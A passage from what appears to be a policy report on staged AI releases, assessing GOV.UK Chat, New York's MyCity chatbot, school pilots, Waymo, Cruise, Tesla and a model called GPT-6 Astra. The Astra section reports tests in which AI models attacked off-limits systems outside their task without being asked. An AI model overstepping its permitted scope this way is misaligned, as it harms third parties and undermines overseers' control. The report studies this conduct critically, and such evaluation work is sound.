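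The kinds of harm were limited because Chat can't decide a claim or change anyone's records, and it links to the original guidance so that people can check its answers. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the developer also had the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI, examine Chat before release. But the developer widened access without a published exit condition. It wrote that it felt confident, but did not name an accuracy figure that would have made it wait. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called Chat "experimental" three months after the official launch.

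### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a similar chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. The following March, The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and restaurants could refuse cash, both of which city rules forbid. The chatbot also said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

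The chatbot's page had carried a warning that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". That is too vague to count as stating the flaw, because an employer could not tell from it that answers about wages were unreliable. Officials had meanwhile been praising the chatbot, and one told a panel that month that it had earned people's trust and that the government must not lose that trust "even one time".

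Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but left it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). He promised to fix it and make it the best in the world, but set no deadline or target. The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

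A year later the city widened the chatbot's scope to general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable in December 2025. When auditors asked about business waste, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It could answer a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors feared that this sensitivity to word order would disadvantage people who speak English as a second language.

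The city's technology office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of recorded answers instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions, they calculated rates of 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. These rates are close to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, but the percentages cannot be compared because the two evaluations used different questions and marking schemes.

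The auditors and the office also disagreed about how satisfied users were. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback. The office reported about 2%, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The people who rate answers are often the annoyed ones, so 71% is probably too high, but the office's method would give almost any chatbot a good score.

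The office told the auditors that it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, so the trial had no planned end. A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, ended it. In January 2026, while looking for savings, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had removed it by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city took 22 months to act on a flaw that reporters had found by asking only a few questions.

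### Two school projects that stayed small

Other public bodies have held systems back. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects from a large public education system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, to help schools find children who may need a referral. The other analyses recordings of pupils reading aloud for signs of early learning difficulties.

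The photograph project had its first data and an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools then took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The team has used the system in about a dozen schools. It chose not to expand faster because its data covered too narrow a range of pupils, and because it needed qualified staff to help the children the system identified and a legal basis for sharing their health data.

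The team abandoned its original plan for the reading project because the necessary data did not exist. The replacement is in a limited pilot. Internal reviewers made any wider use conditional on limits on who may see a child's risk score, checks against existing screening methods, safeguards against stigma and a formal route for referrals.

These conditions concern the schools as much as the software. Suppose the reading tool correctly identifies 500 children who need help, but the district's specialists can see only 100. A more accurate model would not help the other 400, who would be labeled as needing support but not receive it. Testing the model alone would not reveal the shortage of specialists.

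Legara and colleagues, who work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, present the cases as examples, not as proof that their checklist for institutions works, and call for independent teams to try it elsewhere. They don't report either system's error rate or estimate the harm from the delay, though some children who needed help presumably went without it. The staging worked in one respect, since the institution found out that it was not ready while few children were involved.

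### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have produced the best evidence about a staged release, because governments count the crashes of people driving on the same streets. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

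| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars spend the most time. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It raises the human injury figure because American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

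Each of these choices could be wrong, but the result holds up well. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes. Its injury crash rate is similar across cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If Waymo had overestimated the human rate in San Francisco, its overall advantage would shrink. But even if the human rate were as low everywhere as it is in Phoenix, Waymo would have about two-thirds fewer injury crashes.

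The result for serious crashes is less certain because there were only three. A standard statistical interval for a count of three goes up to almost nine, and even nine would be about 85% below the human figure. The advantage has also lasted as Waymo expanded. Its earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the latest figure is 93%.

Waymo's advantage is smaller for some kinds of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up almost half of its injury crashes.

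Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. They also note that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance would be enough only if nobody had died, and Waymo's main comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

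Waymo chose the methods and published the results, but outsiders can check more of its evaluation than for most AI systems. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and it lists the report numbers so that researchers can repeat the calculation.

### Waymo's recalls

Crash comparisons leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times Waymo cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. One car did so while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. If one such pass in 1,000 injures a child, there is about a 2% chance that 19 passes would add even one injury to Waymo's record.

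Waymo updated its software that November and then filed a formal recall. The district reported at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

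Waymo's other recent recalls had mixed results.

| Flaw | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into flooded roads, April 2026 | New weather and map restrictions the same day | A recall of 3,791 cars four days later |
| Entering closed freeway construction zones, 13 times by June 2026 | No freeway driving while Waymo worked on a fix | Eleven incidents in closed lanes in October and November |
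| Forgetting a police officer's hand signal, May 2026 | A software update from mid-September | Update complete on 6 November |

Waymo responded quickly to the flood flaw because it owns every car and can change them all at once, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains. It took much longer to respond to the hand-signal flaw. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but moved off and crashed when traffic briefly hid the officer. Waymo began sending out the update four months later.

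Of these flaws, the freeway one counts most against the staged approach. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo voluntarily restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It then went back to freeways, and its cars again entered closed lanes. California barred them from its freeways in November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and filed another recall, for 4,488 cars. Nobody was hurt in the latest incidents, but Waymo had let its cars back on freeways before it had fixed the problem, or at least a closely related one.

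The injury figures are still valid, since a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be bad at things most drivers handle easily. But this makes a good average weak evidence about any particular flaw. Regulators need a separate count of known mistakes, such as passing stopped school buses, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco and then took all its cars off the road. In August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. About a week later, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, state officials had it halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

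The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide and recalled all 950 for a software change. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The small fleet had limited how many people the flaw could affect, but earlier stages had not revealed it because it appeared only when someone was trapped under a car. Cruise then lost the trust it needed for another attempt because of how it handled the crash.

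Tesla sells driving software to car owners, who must watch the road and be ready to take over. The company gave the software to a small group of customers in 2020, added drivers who did well on its own safety score, and by late 2022 offered it to everyone in North America who had paid for it. Like other hand-picked testers, these careful drivers probably caught more of the software's mistakes than later customers would.

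Relying on drivers also makes Tesla's record harder to interpret than Waymo's, because any crash rate measures the software and the driver together. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars whose software could break traffic laws at intersections. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, into cars that broke traffic laws, after what BGR says were 58 incident reports. The subject of the second investigation suggests that the 2023 recall had not fixed the problem, though an investigation is not a finding of fault.

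### GPT-6 Astra inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard hacking tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to attack off-limits systems, while Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's launch, the AI Security Institute published results from testing a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested on systems outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

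Safeguards blocked nothing in either test, so the missing safeguards don't explain the disagreement. The tests more likely disagree because they measured different things. OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models try to attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in almost all of them. The results would be close to the institute's, even though both models were equally willing. The institute's figures therefore don't establish that Astra is less restrained.

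They do show that Astra sometimes oversteps badly. OpenAI may have suppressed the specific behaviour it had seen without fixing the cause, as Greenblatt suspected. Astra may also have recognised one test more easily than the other. Astra's zero on OpenAI's test is still progress over Sol, but the institute's result is a good reason not to generalise from it.

Neither result predicts how often Astra attacks anything in ordinary use, because customers get the model with its safeguards on and few of them give it hacking tasks. The public learned of the institute's result only after the launch, which is the important point for the decision to release.

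### Why this evidence is weaker than it looks

Most of these evaluations have no comparison group, so nobody knows what would have happened with a different release. Waymo's evaluation has one, although it is not a randomized trial. The British government could have learned more by offering GOV.UK Chat to a random half of its app's users. The app had 563,000 registered users at the official launch, enough to check whether people with access made fewer mistakes on their forms or fewer calls to helplines.

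Self-reporting is a problem even when everyone is honest, because the developer chooses what to count. In New York, a system that was 85% accurate in its worst week by one denominator was more than 95% accurate by another. Only an auditor with access to the data could discover this.

Some harms are never recorded. A waiter whose employer kept part of the tips on the MyCity chatbot's advice would probably not know that a chatbot was involved. The MyCity audit counted answers and ratings, and could not count such cases. A reader who believed a story written by GPT-2 would probably not know its source either. These gaps usually make a release look safer than it was, but benefits, such as an avoided crash, can also go unrecorded.

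Developers may also credit staging with preventing harm that would not have happened anyway. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse, but this could be because staging worked or because the model was not very dangerous. Students at Brown University had published a similar model at the time, which allows a partial comparison. OpenAI saw no significant move towards misusing language models of any kind, so GPT-2 would probably have done little damage even if released all at once.

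It is especially hard to tell whether staging prevents rare disasters. Suppose an observer thinks staging is equally likely to prevent a certain disaster completely or to make no difference, and that each release without effective staging has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. After one release with no disaster, the observer's confidence that staging works should rise only from 50% to 50.3%. After 20 such releases, it would still be only 55%. A run of successful launches is therefore poor evidence about whether the precautions were necessary.

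The answers below concern how each release went, which is easier to judge than whether staging caused the result. No developer stated a maximum harm in advance, so no case fully meets the definition of bounded harm. "Partly" in the bounded harm column means something limited how many people the flaw could affect or what it could do to them.

| Case | Flaw stated beforehand? | Harm bounded? | Early stage revealed what mattered? | Upgrade fixed it? |
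|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | No, since OpenAI could not recall it | Partly: little visible misuse, but skilled groups were hard to observe | No |
| GOV.UK Chat | Yes | Partly: it only gives information | Yes | Partly: 90% accuracy, up from 76% |
| MyCity chatbot | Only in a general warning | No | Yes, but the city kept going | No, and the city closed it |
| School projects | Yes | Partly: both stayed small | Yes | Not yet |
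| Waymo | Rarely | Partly: Waymo can restrict every car at once | Partly: some flaws appeared only after expansion | Not for school buses or closed freeway lanes |
| Cruise | No | Partly: a small fleet | No | Too late to save the service |
| Tesla | Partly: drivers had to supervise | No | Unclear, since Tesla favoured careful drivers | Apparently not |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly | Partly: limits on advanced hacking | Unclear: the restricted stage lasted only days | Not in GPT-6.1; unclear for GPT-6.2 |
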